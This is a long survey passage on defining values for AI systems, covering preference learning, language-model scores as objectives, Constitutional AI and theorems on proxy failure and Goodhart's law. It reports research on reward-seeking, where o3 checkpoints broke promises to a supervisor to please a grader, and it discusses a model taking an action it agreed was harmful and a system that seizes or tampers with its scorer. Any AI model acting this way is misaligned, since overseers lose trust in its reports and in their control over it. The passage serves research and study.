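The sample probably overstates how much the field uses preferences, because three of the four starting papers were about training AI on human preferences or feedback, and papers that cite them are likely to use similar methods. This bias affects the finding about definitions less, but it was hard to judge whether a paper defined "values". The readers agreed 75 per cent of the time, and scored only 0.22 on a standard measure of agreement, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. It is still plausible that many papers leave "values" undefined, but the exact percentage deserves little weight.

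Defenders of preferences can reasonably reply that they treat choices as evidence of what people would prefer if they were better informed and had thought for longer, without claiming that every choice reveals a value. They can also include reasons in the comparisons. The two carers disagree about whether to lock the door when the road is closed, so asking about that case would reveal the difference between them. If a difference in values never affected any comparison, even between imaginary cases, it wouldn't affect what a machine should do. Agreed standards for a good assistant still depend partly on preferences, because someone has to find out which standards people would accept.

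In the discussion of *What is ambitious value learning?*, its author gives a similar reply to the objection that people are too inconsistent to have a utility function. If someone could rank every possible course of action, the designer could take the best one and choose a utility function that makes it optimal. Another reader responds that this relies on a notion of "best" that nobody knows how to make precise. The author's reply also assumes a complete ranking, which would be impossible if some goods were incomparable.

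The critique is therefore a strong objection to defining the good by people's recorded choices, but a weaker one to using their preferences as evidence for it. A complete set of preferences over every imaginable case would capture how people's reasons affect their choices, but no designer will ever have one. A designer with a few hundred comparisons may learn more about the next case by asking the carers why they want the door locked than by asking them for another hundred comparisons.

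## Using a language model's grasp of values as the definition

People usually explain what they value in words, and a large language model learns from far more of those explanations than a care home could collect. The model is a neural network trained to predict text and then, usually, to answer questions. If a designer describes two mornings in the home and asks which is better, a current model will pick one and give reasons, even if nobody has described those mornings before.

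It is easy to turn these answers into an objective. The designer keeps the model's weights fixed and writes a prompt asking for a mark out of 100 for any description of a year in the home. The model assigns a probability to each possible mark, so the value of a description d can be the average mark:

V(d) = the sum of m × P(m, given the prompt and d) over every mark m.

Suppose the model gives a year with the garden open a 20 per cent chance of 60, a 50 per cent chance of 70 and a 30 per cent chance of 80. Then V = 12 + 35 + 24 = 71.

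Like the face-recognition network, V is an exact function with a finite definition, given by the weights and the prompt, and a computer can calculate any of its values in seconds. Whether V compares outcomes correctly is still an open question. V also marks descriptions of years rather than the years themselves, so if a description leaves out the sedatives in the tea, they won't affect the mark.

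### Barnett's argument

Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that language models had made part of the problem of specifying values easier than some researchers had expected. The argument is about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work on risks from advanced AI, and about GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. It has four steps:

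1. MIRI's researchers wanted an explicit function that rates outcomes about as people would. They expected it to be hard to find, largely because human values are complex. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task".
2. GPT-4 can tell good outcomes from bad ones nearly as reliably as an ordinary person, and anyone can ask it and read the answer.
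3. A later model that also handles images and other kinds of input could therefore serve as an adequate "human value function".
4. So this part of the problem is easier than MIRI's researchers had suggested.

Barnett does not say MIRI predicted that machines would fail to understand people. A machine could understand human values perfectly and still lie about them or stay silent, whereas a function has to return a judgment whenever someone queries it. Barnett also doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about anything.

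Barnett takes the standard for "adequate" from Yudkowsky's story of the Outcome Pump. The wish to save the mother failed because it left out most of the judgements the user would have made. Those are an ordinary person's judgements, so Barnett thinks it unreasonable to demand better ones now. This is a fair reading of the story, but the Outcome Pump could select from every possible course of events, including many that an ordinary person might at first misjudge.

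In a 2017 talk, Soares described the magic broom in *Fantasia*, which floods the room after Mickey Mouse tells it to fill a cauldron, as a fairly realistic picture of AI. Barnett later wrote that many people around 2015 had expected a machine to follow its stated goal to the letter, whatever its designers meant. Language models usually do what the user meant. This is evidence against that expectation for everyday instructions, but weaker evidence about machines that search much harder for ways to raise a score.

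### The reply from MIRI

Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligent machine to have trouble predicting human judgements. In his view, the hard part is making the machine prefer the outcomes that people value. The complexity of value matters because all that detail has to get into the machine's preferences, not just its beliefs. He compared progress in prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might need good bearings but doesn't fail because of bad ones.

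Barnett answered that this missed the point. He argued that if a designer has an explicit function, the machine only needs the goal of maximising that function, which is much easier to specify than the whole of human values. Someone following the debate summed this up as a one-line instruction to ask GPT what is good. A critic responded that "dial a random number and ask whoever answers" is just as short, but that nobody thinks it solves the problem.

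Unlike a stranger on the telephone, a language model can read the full details of thousands of plans and score each one, so a system can consult it at every step of its planning. But neither the model nor the stranger makes the system care about the answer. Yudkowsky also pointed out that something physical has to deliver the scores. If a person delivers them by pressing a button, a system that wants high scores may discover that it can also get them by drugging the person or seizing the button. Barnett was more optimistic that people could keep control of the scoring, partly because checking a plan is easier than devising one.

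Another participant argued that the more a machine knows about the world, the less extra information it takes to specify anything in it as a goal. This makes both "the residents' welfare" and "whatever gets a high mark" easier to specify. If both goals lead to the same behaviour in training, the machine may end up with either, and better knowledge of the world doesn't by itself favour the right one.

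The two sides also mean different things by human values. Barnett means roughly what people say when asked, while MIRI's researchers often mean something closer to what people would want after long reflection. A designer could ask a language model to predict the results of that reflection, but Soares expects small flaws in its understanding of human reasoning to produce large differences in the conclusions.

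*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also argues that a machine with partly humanlike preferences would not necessarily give human welfare even a small share of its attention. It might care about something close to welfare, such as people looking cheerful, and once it had better ways of producing that appearance, it might do nothing for the people themselves. For people to do well, its preferences have to include flourishing people specifically.

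Much of the argument is about what people wrote years earlier. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted such good language abilities so early. For anyone trying to formalise a moral good, it is more useful to separate three claims that the debate tends to run together:

- Stating values: the model's verdicts match those of people.
- Serving as an objective: the verdicts are consistent and precise enough to guide a system, and training on them produces a system that pursues the good.
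- Surviving optimisation: the score remains right for the unusual options that a powerful search would find.

GPT-4's good answers are evidence mainly for the claim about stating values. Yudkowsky's doubts are about the other two.

### Agreement with people's verdicts

In early tests, models were trained to predict people's moral judgements. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes Delphi, a model trained on 1.75 million of these judgements. Its answers to dilemmas seemed intuitive to many people, but most of the judgements came from educated crowd workers in the United States, so they were a narrow sample of people's values.

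Later researchers gave language models the dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. According to the same survey, larger models come close to people's aggregate preferences but exaggerate them, choosing almost deterministically. The exaggeration matters for an objective because trade-offs depend on the size of a preference as well as its direction. Suppose 60 per cent of people would choose the solitary walk over a morning indoors, and a model chooses it 98 per cent of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between the two options' scores is 0.4 for the people and 3.9 for the language model. A system using the larger gap would give up far too much of other goods to provide the walk.

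*Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) compared five models with people on a case in which someone could disclose a problem or keep quiet. Across four versions of the case, the models' average ratings of the person's character correlated with people's first-hand ratings at between 0.90 and 0.95. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because with only four averages, unrelated ratings would reach 0.90 about one time in twenty. A correlation also doesn't measure differences in level. If people gave the four versions 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a model gave them 4, 4.5, 5 and 5.5, the correlation would be a perfect 1.

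The same research found that models and people differed more over what had motivated the person. On a six-point scale, models rated helpful motives 1.13 points higher than people did, and competitive motives 1.07 points lower. If a carer reports a colleague's mistake, a model and a manager might both approve, but only the manager might suspect that the carer wants the colleague's job. That suspicion has little bearing on whether the report was right, but it greatly affects what the manager expects the carer to do next time.

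In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon and Centa Strahovnik (2026) found a similar pattern across five areas of morality. They collected verdicts and reasons from people and from several families of models on 500 cases. The models' verdicts often matched the majority verdict, but even then their reasons differed in how much they emphasized considerations such as harm, respect, promises and what people deserve. They conclude that tests based only on verdicts can be misleadingly reassuring.

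That seems right for new cases, where a different reason may lead to a different verdict. But stated reasons are imperfect evidence of what produces a judgement, as Johansson's experiment with swapped photographs showed, so some of the difference may be in how people and models explain themselves.

The evidence on whether larger models do better is mixed. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which larger models matched human moral and political values more closely, and other work in which people rated a model's moral advice as at least comparable to a professional ethicist's. But *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that newer and larger models from every major provider moved further from the average answers of a representative sample of American adults. Most gave more weight than the sample did to considerations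 that liberals tend to stress, and less to those that conservatives do. This was a single survey in one country, and models that moved away from the American average could have moved closer to the values of other people.

Many tests also don't allow a good answer to a hard case. The prompt in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025), for instance, lets a model call someone's behaviour only "acceptable" or "unacceptable". Like other forced choices, it can't show that two options are incomparable.

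### Consistency and its limits

An objective has to be consistent as well as plausible. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) describes research in which models made many pairwise choices and the researchers fitted utility functions to them. Larger models had fewer circular preferences and came closer to ranking gambles by expected utility. So a language model's choices can pass many tests for having a utility function, but that function may be the wrong one. In the same research, some models valued their own well-being above people's in some contexts, and valued human lives differently depending on the country.

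Different models also give different answers to moral questions. Pierucci and colleagues report that, on everyday dilemmas from an online forum, each model was fairly consistent with itself, but agreement between models was low. A designer who defines the good by a model's answers therefore still has to choose a model, and that choice is partly a moral one, like choosing how long an idealised carer should reflect.

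Rewording a case is a simple way to test whether a model is judging the case or recognising familiar text. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) confirmed that models matched people's judgements on 30 moral scenarios, then changed a few words in them and found that the agreement dropped sharply. People objected to traps for stray cats but not to traps for rats. They also thought it much less moral to campaign for the release of rightly convicted prisoners than of wrongly convicted ones, but the models rated the two campaigns about the same.

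The four models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Centaur, all far behind the best models of late 2026, so the result is a poor guide to how often current models make such mistakes. It still shows that a model can score highly on well-known scenarios without relying on a general grasp of the values involved, so designers should write new cases for their tests.

Irrelevant details can change a model's verdict too. Zhang (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, added 60 emotionally charged but irrelevant images and stories to existing moral tests. They shifted models' judgements by more than 30 per cent, even when the right answer was clear. Psychologists have found that the smell of cinnamon rolls or a noisy room can affect people's moral judgements, so this instability doesn't show that models judge worse than people do.

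Sensitivity to how a year is described is a more serious problem when the model's score, V, is used as a definition. If V defines how good a year is, then adding a sad photograph that lowers V makes the year itself worse. A designer could instead define the value as an average over many wordings. Suppose five accurate descriptions of the same year get 62, 65, 68, 71 and 74. The average is 68, but because the scores spread over 12 points, the system shouldn't choose between this year and one that averages 70 without asking the residents.

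Averaging scores across wordings reduces the effect of accidental differences between them but doesn't remove a bias they all share. It also works only if whoever writes the wordings has no stake in the score. A system that writes its own reports could learn which irrelevant details raise the score and include them every time.

A model's moral answers can also vary with language and audience. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that models' moral judgements match people's better in some languages than in others, and *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* cites evidence that models adapt their moral justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking. A resident's daughter and the home's accountant might get different justifications for the same locked door. The designer can remove this variation by fixing the language and the supposed reader in the prompt, but then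 has to decide whose language and which reader to use.

### Constitutions

A company can write down the values it wants a model to have, instead of relying on whatever values the model picks up from its training text. Such a document is often called a constitution, and Anthropic, which developed this approach, published a new one for its Claude models in January 2026. The document affects a model's behaviour through training, rather than running like a computer program. Pierucci and colleagues describe the two training stages of the original method, Constitutional AI.

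In the supervised stage, researchers began with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it requests designed to produce harmful answers. The model wrote an answer, criticised it according to the constitution's principles and then revised it. The researchers then trained another model on the revised answers.

In the reinforcement learning stage, that model generated two answers to each request. A feedback model received both answers as a multiple-choice question, along with one principle drawn at random from the constitution. The probabilities it assigned to the two options became a label for the strength of its preference. A separate preference model learned from these labels to give any answer a single score, and training then pushed the first model towards answers with high scores. The feedback model replaced human raters for judgements of harm.

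Pierucci and colleagues object that the last steps undo much of the benefit of using words. A constitution can describe many values and how they relate, but the preference model reduces them to one number, which can hide conflicts between them. When the resident with dementia asks about a long-dead spouse, for example, one answer gently tells the truth and the other changes the subject. The feedback model might prefer the truthful answer with probability 90 per cent when given a principle about honesty, but only 20 per cent when given one about comfort.

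| Principles in the constitution | Average preference for the truthful answer | Gap between the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| One on honesty, one on comfort | 55% | 0.20 |
| Three on honesty, one on comfort | 72.5% | 0.97 |
| One on honesty, three on comfort | 37.5% | −0.51 |

With one principle of each kind, the two answers get nearly the same score. Two answers that differed only by a comma would too, so the score can't be used to tell a serious conflict from a trivial difference. The table also shows that stating a principle three times in slightly different words gives it more weight, so the number of entries on a list can determine the answer to a moral question that its writers never discussed.

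The objection is a strong reason not to treat the score as a complete record of the constitution, but it doesn't show that a single score must use fixed weights. The preference model's input is the whole conversation, so it can give honesty more weight when a resident asks about a diagnosis and comfort more weight when the same resident is frightened at night. The supervised stage also uses the principles as text, without a score. But the score omits the reasons for a verdict and doesn't indicate when two answers are incomparable. Pierucci and colleagues add that the score can't represent groups of people whose preferences really conflict.

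A designer can avoid some of this loss by asking the feedback model about each principle separately and keeping the results, here 90 per cent on honesty and 20 per cent on comfort. This gives a vector of rewards like those for health and freedom, which also need a rule to combine them. The home's owners could at least see from the vector that there was a conflict to resolve.

### The gap between judging and acting

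Even with a good evaluator, a system trained on its scores may not pursue what the evaluator was meant to measure. During training, the evaluator is an automated process that scores the system's outputs in place of the designer. As long as it rewards the behaviour the designer intended, a system that aims to do what the designer intended behaves the same way as one that aims for high scores. To tell them apart, someone has to change what the system believes about the evaluator.

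Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run and trained two copies of each on invented documents with opposite messages. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other set, these preferences were swapped. They trained the models on these claims instead of putting them in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve the prompt or recognise a test.

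Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. They ran about 300 trials for each condition:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

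The late version followed its beliefs about the grader much more closely, even though OpenAI's leadership supposedly wanted the opposite each time. Højmark and colleagues found a similar average trend across 14 coding tests with harmless preferences, such as which quotation marks to use. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and developers, behaviour changed comparatively little over the training run, so later versions were not just more responsive to documents in general.

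These versions had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the model the public used, and the strength of the trend varied between tests. But the figures do show that training on grades can make a system more sensitive to the grader. Højmark and colleagues also doubt that more varied training cases would fix this, since a system that correctly predicts what the grader rewards will score well on those too.

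For the care home, this means that a system trained on V could pass every ordinary test and still pursue high values of V instead of the residents' welfare. The difference would appear only where V was wrong or where nobody was grading its behavior. The system would then have the wrong goal even though Barnett's function adequately described what people value.

The UK AI Security Institute found a more direct gap in cybersecurity tests. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, a model agreed that an action would be harmful and then took it anyway. A designer may still be able to use verdicts that the acting model ignores. One copy of a model can plan the day while another marks each plan, and the home can block any plan that gets a low mark. The marking copy then only has to recognise a bad plan from an accurate description, not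 control its own behaviour, and the home has to make sure that the planning copy doesn't write that description.

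## Working out the harm done by an incomplete or slightly wrong objective

A language model's score for a year in the care home will sometimes be wrong, as will a score from a formula or from a model fitted to comparisons. Each score is a proxy for true utility, the function that ranks outcomes correctly. The harm a proxy does depends more on where its errors are than on their average size.

In the best case, the proxy is nearly right everywhere. Suppose that for every possible plan x, the proxy score P(x) is within ε of the true utility U(x). Let b be the plan with the highest true utility, and let a be the plan with the highest proxy score, which the system chooses. Then

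U(a) ≥ P(a) − ε ≥ P(b) − ε ≥ U(b) − 2ε.

The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because no plan scores higher than a. The chosen plan is therefore at most 2ε worse than the best one. If scores out of 100 are never more than 3 points off, the chosen plan is at most 6 points worse than the best, however many plans the system searches.

The bound fails if even one plan breaks the limit. Suppose the system scores 1,000 plans. It scores 999 correctly, all below 100, but gives 100 to the other, which puts sedatives in the tea and deserves 10. The average error is only 0.09 points, but the system chooses that plan. A designer who checks 20 of the 1,000 plans at random has a 98 per cent chance of missing the error.

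### Leaving out a good

Designers often leave whole goods out of an objective because they can't measure them. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a state of the world as a list of amounts, one for each attribute that people value. Raising any attribute increases true utility but uses more resources, and only states within a fixed resource limit are possible. Each attribute has a minimum. A machine changes the world step by step to increase a proxy that rises with some of the attributes and leaves out the rest.

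They prove that if this process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum there. Suppose the care home's objective leaves out freedom, and freedom is still above its minimum. The system could reduce freedom slightly and use the saved staff time to improve health. Health is part of the objective, so the score would rise, which means the process hadn't finished. The system would reduce freedom because it uses up resources and adds nothing to the score, even if the system has no hostility to freedom.

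Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own example is a website that recommends posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement in the proxy. If no attribute can fall below zero, the process might go like this, with an invented starting point:

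| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

A designer who checked partway through would see the proxy and true utility rising together and would have no reason to expect true utility to fall later.

The theorem doesn't show that the final state is always bad. If the care home's objective omitted only the number of spare teaspoons, reducing that number to its minimum would do little harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore prove a second theorem about when an incomplete proxy is certain to do serious harm, using a condition called compactness. For any level of utility, however low, the set of all states that are within the cost limit and at least that good, ignoring the minimums, must be compact. Roughly,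 this means that anyone who keeps moving in one direction will eventually either exceed the cost limit or fall below the chosen level of utility.

If the condition holds at every level, optimizing any incomplete proxy can push true utility below any given level, provided the minimum of a missing attribute is low enough. If the condition fails, this result does not hold for at least one incomplete proxy.

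### Neth's conditions for proxy failure

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth examines the second theorem using two goods, happiness x and beauty y. True utility is x + y, neither good can fall below zero, and the two goods are limited by 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Each extra unit of a good therefore uses up twice as much of the limit as the one before. The best state has about 3.32 of each good, for a total utility of about 6.64.

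Suppose beauty is hard to measure, so the system maximises happiness alone. It reduces beauty (y) to 0, which leaves 2ˣ = 19, so happiness (x) is about 4.25 and true utility is also 4.25. If the world started with 3 of each good, true utility has fallen from 6 to 4.25. The last part of the process is the most wasteful, because reducing beauty from 1 to 0 raises happiness only from 4.17 to 4.25.

If the world started with 2 of each good, however, maximising the proxy raises true utility from 4 to 4.25. This illustrates Neth's first objection, that compactness is too weak to explain when proxies fail. The example satisfies compactness, but true utility still rises because beauty can't fall below zero. The theorem shows only that true utility would fall if that minimum were low enough.

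Neth's second objection is that compactness is also too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit. If nothing can be worse than −100, then every feasible state is at least that good, and the set of all feasible states isn't compact because, without the minimums, the attributes could fall for ever. But proxies can fail even when there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth shows this by replacing x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which always lies between 0 and 1 and ranks the states in the same order. Compactness now fails, but maximising happiness still leads to the same poor corner.

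Neth proposes two other conditions:

- Minimal Balance: in every possible state with the highest true utility, at least one good missing from the proxy is above its minimum.
- Actual Balance: at least one missing good is above its minimum now, and every possible state in which that good is at its minimum is worse than the present one.

Combined with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem, Minimal Balance implies that maximising the proxy never gives the best result, and Actual Balance implies that it eventually gives a worse result than doing nothing. Happiness and beauty meet Minimal Balance from either starting point. They meet Actual Balance from (3, 3) but not from (2, 2), because a world without beauty can reach at most 4.25, which is less than the 6 at (3, 3) but more than the 4 at (2, 2).

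Actual Balance depends only on how states rank, so it doesn't require a scale built from gambles. Neth notes that the ranking can be incomplete. The care home's owners could accept the condition without knowing how to compare a solitary walk with a morning indoors, as long as they are sure that a year with no freedom would be worse than this year.

The condition is plausible for a good as important as freedom in a home that is already run fairly well, but less plausible where things are going badly. During a dangerous epidemic, a year of locked doors might be better than the present situation, just as maximising happiness is better than staying at (2, 2). The argument against incomplete objectives is therefore strongest where people already have a reasonable balance of goods.

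Neth also defines two measures of the damage. Ideal proxy loss compares the proxy's result with the best possible state, and is about 2.4 here. Actual proxy loss compares the proxy's result with the present state, and is about 1.75 starting from (3, 3) and −0.25 starting from (2, 2). Finding and maximising true utility would be worthwhile if doing so used up less than 2.4 units of utility. These results don't show how soon the harm begins, because the theorem describes only where the process ends.

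Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The first is to have the system keep every missing attribute at its present level, so that it can't raise its score by sacrificing something the score doesn't measure. The second is to keep changing the proxy. At (4, 1), for example, a little extra spending adds eight times as much beauty as happiness, so the designer would tell the system to give up some happiness for beauty. They prove that combining the two remedies leads to the best state, given compactness and some further conditions on the shape of the functions.

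Neth objects that both remedies require people to measure the things they left out of the objective because they couldn't measure them. If the care home could track freedom well enough to hold it constant, it could have put freedom in the objective. Neth thinks it is more realistic to stop the system when life seems to be getting worse, though people may notice too late or misjudge the cause.

### One misjudged state

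An objective can include everything people care about and still be wrong about particular cases. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) imagine researchers who train a machine until its values pass a test of similarity to human values, and then let it optimise the world. They call the machine's value function catastrophic if, as its optimising power grows without limit, the expected value by human standards falls to the lowest level possible. This standard is demanding because the fall must happen from every starting point and under every optimisation method that fits their definition.

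Their simplest world has a finite number of states, each with a value from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best imaginable. The test limits the share of states on which the machine and people may disagree. They prove that if people don't consider any state perfect, a catastrophic function can pass as soon as the test allows one state to be wrong, unless people value all states equally. This function copies the human values but changes the value of the worst state to 1.

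Their example is a machine that controls two switches on a railway, where two trains are approaching a junction:

| What the trains do | Human value | Machine's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the second turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only the first turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0 | 1 |

The machine is right about three states out of four, but it prefers the crash. The damage depends on how strongly it optimises. One of Cross and colleagues' models of optimisation is the Boltzmann rule used earlier for human choices, with a number k for optimisation pressure in place of β. If all four railway states start equally likely, the expected human value is:

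| k | Machine with human values | Machine with the flawed values |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.26 |
| 50 | 0.90 | 0.006 |

With weak optimisation, the flawed machine does about as well as chance. With strong optimisation, it almost always causes the crash.

If people do consider some states perfect, a catastrophic function must assign wrong values to all of them and to the worst state. Otherwise, some method of optimisation could settle on a perfect state. In a world of 1,000 states with 50 perfect ones, at least 51 values would have to be wrong. This result assumes that people assign at least three different values. Having many perfect states gives some protection, but only against the worst kind of failure. With fewer errors, the machine might still treat a perfect state and a terrible one as equally good.

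Cross and colleagues also consider a continuous world, such as one described by the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a bounded space. The test requires the machine's values to be within a tolerance α of human values, except on a set of states with total probability below β. Some catastrophic function passes this test however small α and β are. It stays close to human values almost everywhere but has a narrow spike that reaches 1 at the worst state.

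Random testing is unlikely to find such a spike. If the spike covers one state in a million, a thousand random tests have about a 0.1 per cent chance of hitting it. The construction depends on the exception for rare states. If the tolerance held everywhere, the 2ε bound would apply and the machine could lose at most 2α.

### Goods in the wrong proportions

Cross and colleagues study what they call tradeoff proxies, objectives that rise whenever any good increases but may exchange one good for another at the wrong rate. Maximising a tradeoff proxy always leads to the frontier, the set of states where nobody can have more of one good without giving up some of another. But for every point on the frontier, some tradeoff proxy ranks it highest, so the worst result of maximising a tradeoff proxy is as bad as the worst point on the frontier.

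They give the example of a machine that runs a restaurant and values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. With a fixed budget, it can buy good ingredients for a few meals or cheap ones for many. Some proxy for this tradeoff would lead it to serve as many meals as possible and give up customer satisfaction entirely.

Neth's two goods show how large the error in the weights has to be. Suppose the proxy is wx + y, so that w = 1 is correct:

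| Weight w on happiness | Happiness | Beauty | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 2 | 3.74 | 2.74 | 6.47 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 19 or more | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

Doubling the weight on happiness reduces true utility by less than 3 per cent. The designer would have to give happiness 19 times its correct weight to do as much damage as leaving beauty out. If w is 1.1, the proxy is within 0.43 of true utility everywhere, so the 2ε bound limits the loss to about 0.85, but the actual loss is 0.003. Small errors in the weights do little harm here because each extra unit of a good takes more to produce than the last, which discourages extremes.

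Cross and colleagues emphasise that their theorems show only that harmful functions exist, not that training is likely to produce one. A machine wouldn't naturally learn the function with a thin spike. They considered estimating the odds by treating simpler functions as more likely, but the answer depends on which programming language is used to measure simplicity, as it does for Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed explanations of behaviour.

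A rough calculation shows how much the odds of catastrophe depend on the kind of error. Suppose training misjudges one railway state, chosen at random, and gives it a random value between 0 and 1. The result is catastrophic only if that state is the crash and its new value is above 0.9, which has a probability of one in 40.

Suppose there are 10,000 plans, all with true values of at most 0.9, and training gives random values to 100 of them. The chance that at least one of these 100 gets more than 0.9 is over 99.99 per cent, so the plan with the highest score is almost certainly one of them. Although 99 per cent of the values were right, the chosen plan is on average no better than one picked at random. This isn't a catastrophe by Cross and colleagues' definition.

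### Proxies that nobody can hack

A designer might want a guarantee that increasing the proxy reward never makes things worse. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy reward hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward, and unhackable otherwise. An unhackable proxy can still rank two policies as equal when one is better under the true reward.

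One example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room has a true value of 1 point. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot can't partly clean a room. If one choice scores higher on this proxy than another, it cleans at least one more of those two rooms. The other choice can make up at most 1 point by cleaning the kitchen, so its true value is never higher.

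Ignoring differences in value can also be safe or unsafe. If the attic is really worth 1 point, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2, a proxy that gives 1 point for each room is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the proxy is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, although they are worth only 2.5.

These guarantees no longer hold if the robot can act at random. Suppose the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom. One policy always cleans only the attic, which scores 1 on both the proxy and the true reward. Another cleans the attic 90 per cent of the time and always cleans the kitchen, which scores 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 on the true reward. The two rewards therefore rank the policies in opposite orders.

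Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If a machine can choose any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards treats all policies as equal. The same is true if we consider only policies that do nearly as well as possible on the proxy. But if the machine must choose from a finite list of policies that behave differently, there is always a useful unhackable proxy that doesn't copy the true ranking.

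The theorem makes it hard to justify giving a system a narrow task by arguing that the task can't conflict with anything important. Unless a reward for serving lunch on time ranks every policy in the same order as the residents' welfare does, some change in policy that improves punctuality will make the residents worse off.

But Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is very strict. It counts a proxy as hackable even if the proxy reverses the true objective's ranking only in comparisons involving policies that the machine would never find. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward omits the value of solving climate change, but the robot is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. A hackable proxy may therefore do no harm in practice.

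*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less strict definition from Laidlaw and colleagues. It applies to proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, such as the way people behave now. Such a proxy is hackable only if maximising it produces less true reward than the reference policy does. If the cleaning robot now cleans only the attic, the proxy for the attic and bedroom is not hackable, because maximising it gets at least two rooms cleaned. Like Neth's Actual Balance, the definition is about whether optimisation would leave people worse off than they are now, which is usually what the owners of a care home need to know.

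### Heavy-tailed errors

Selecting strongly for high scores on a measure tends to favour options whose scores contain large errors. This is one explanation of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the measure as the true goal plus an error, and examine how well the options with the highest measured scores meet the true goal.

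The harm from selecting on an imperfect measure depends mainly on how often very large errors occur. If the goal and the error both follow normal distributions, the link between the measure and the goal weakens very slowly as selection becomes stricter. If the goal has an upper limit and the error follows an exponential distribution, further selection eventually stops helping but does no harm. If very large errors are more common still, the measure and the goal can become negatively correlated among the top options, so choosing a higher score tends to give a worse result.

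El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rough rule for errors of this last kind. If the measure and the goal have an overall correlation of ρ, selecting a smaller fraction of the options than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, a designer can safely narrow the choice only to the top 14 per cent. Narrowing it safely to the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of about 0.99995. If the errors are normally distributed instead, their formula suggests that a measure with a correlation of 0.99 stays useful until selection reaches roughly one option in 50 billion.

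Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, reach a similar conclusion about errors that are independent of true utility. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. If the errors are heavy-tailed and true utility has much lighter tails, requiring an ever higher score eventually brings expected true utility back to the average for all options. If the errors have light enough tails, expected true utility keeps rising with the required score, provided that true utility has no upper limit.

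Suppose true utility follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The table compares errors drawn from the same distribution with errors whose probability of exceeding x is 1/x² for every x above 1.

| Minimum proxy score | Expected true utility with normal errors | Expected true utility with heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.02 |

If the errors are normally distributed, a score of 10 most likely comes from a good option with a moderately large error in its favour. If they are heavy-tailed, it almost always comes from an ordinary option with an enormous error, because errors exceed 10 one time in a hundred and true utilities practically never do.

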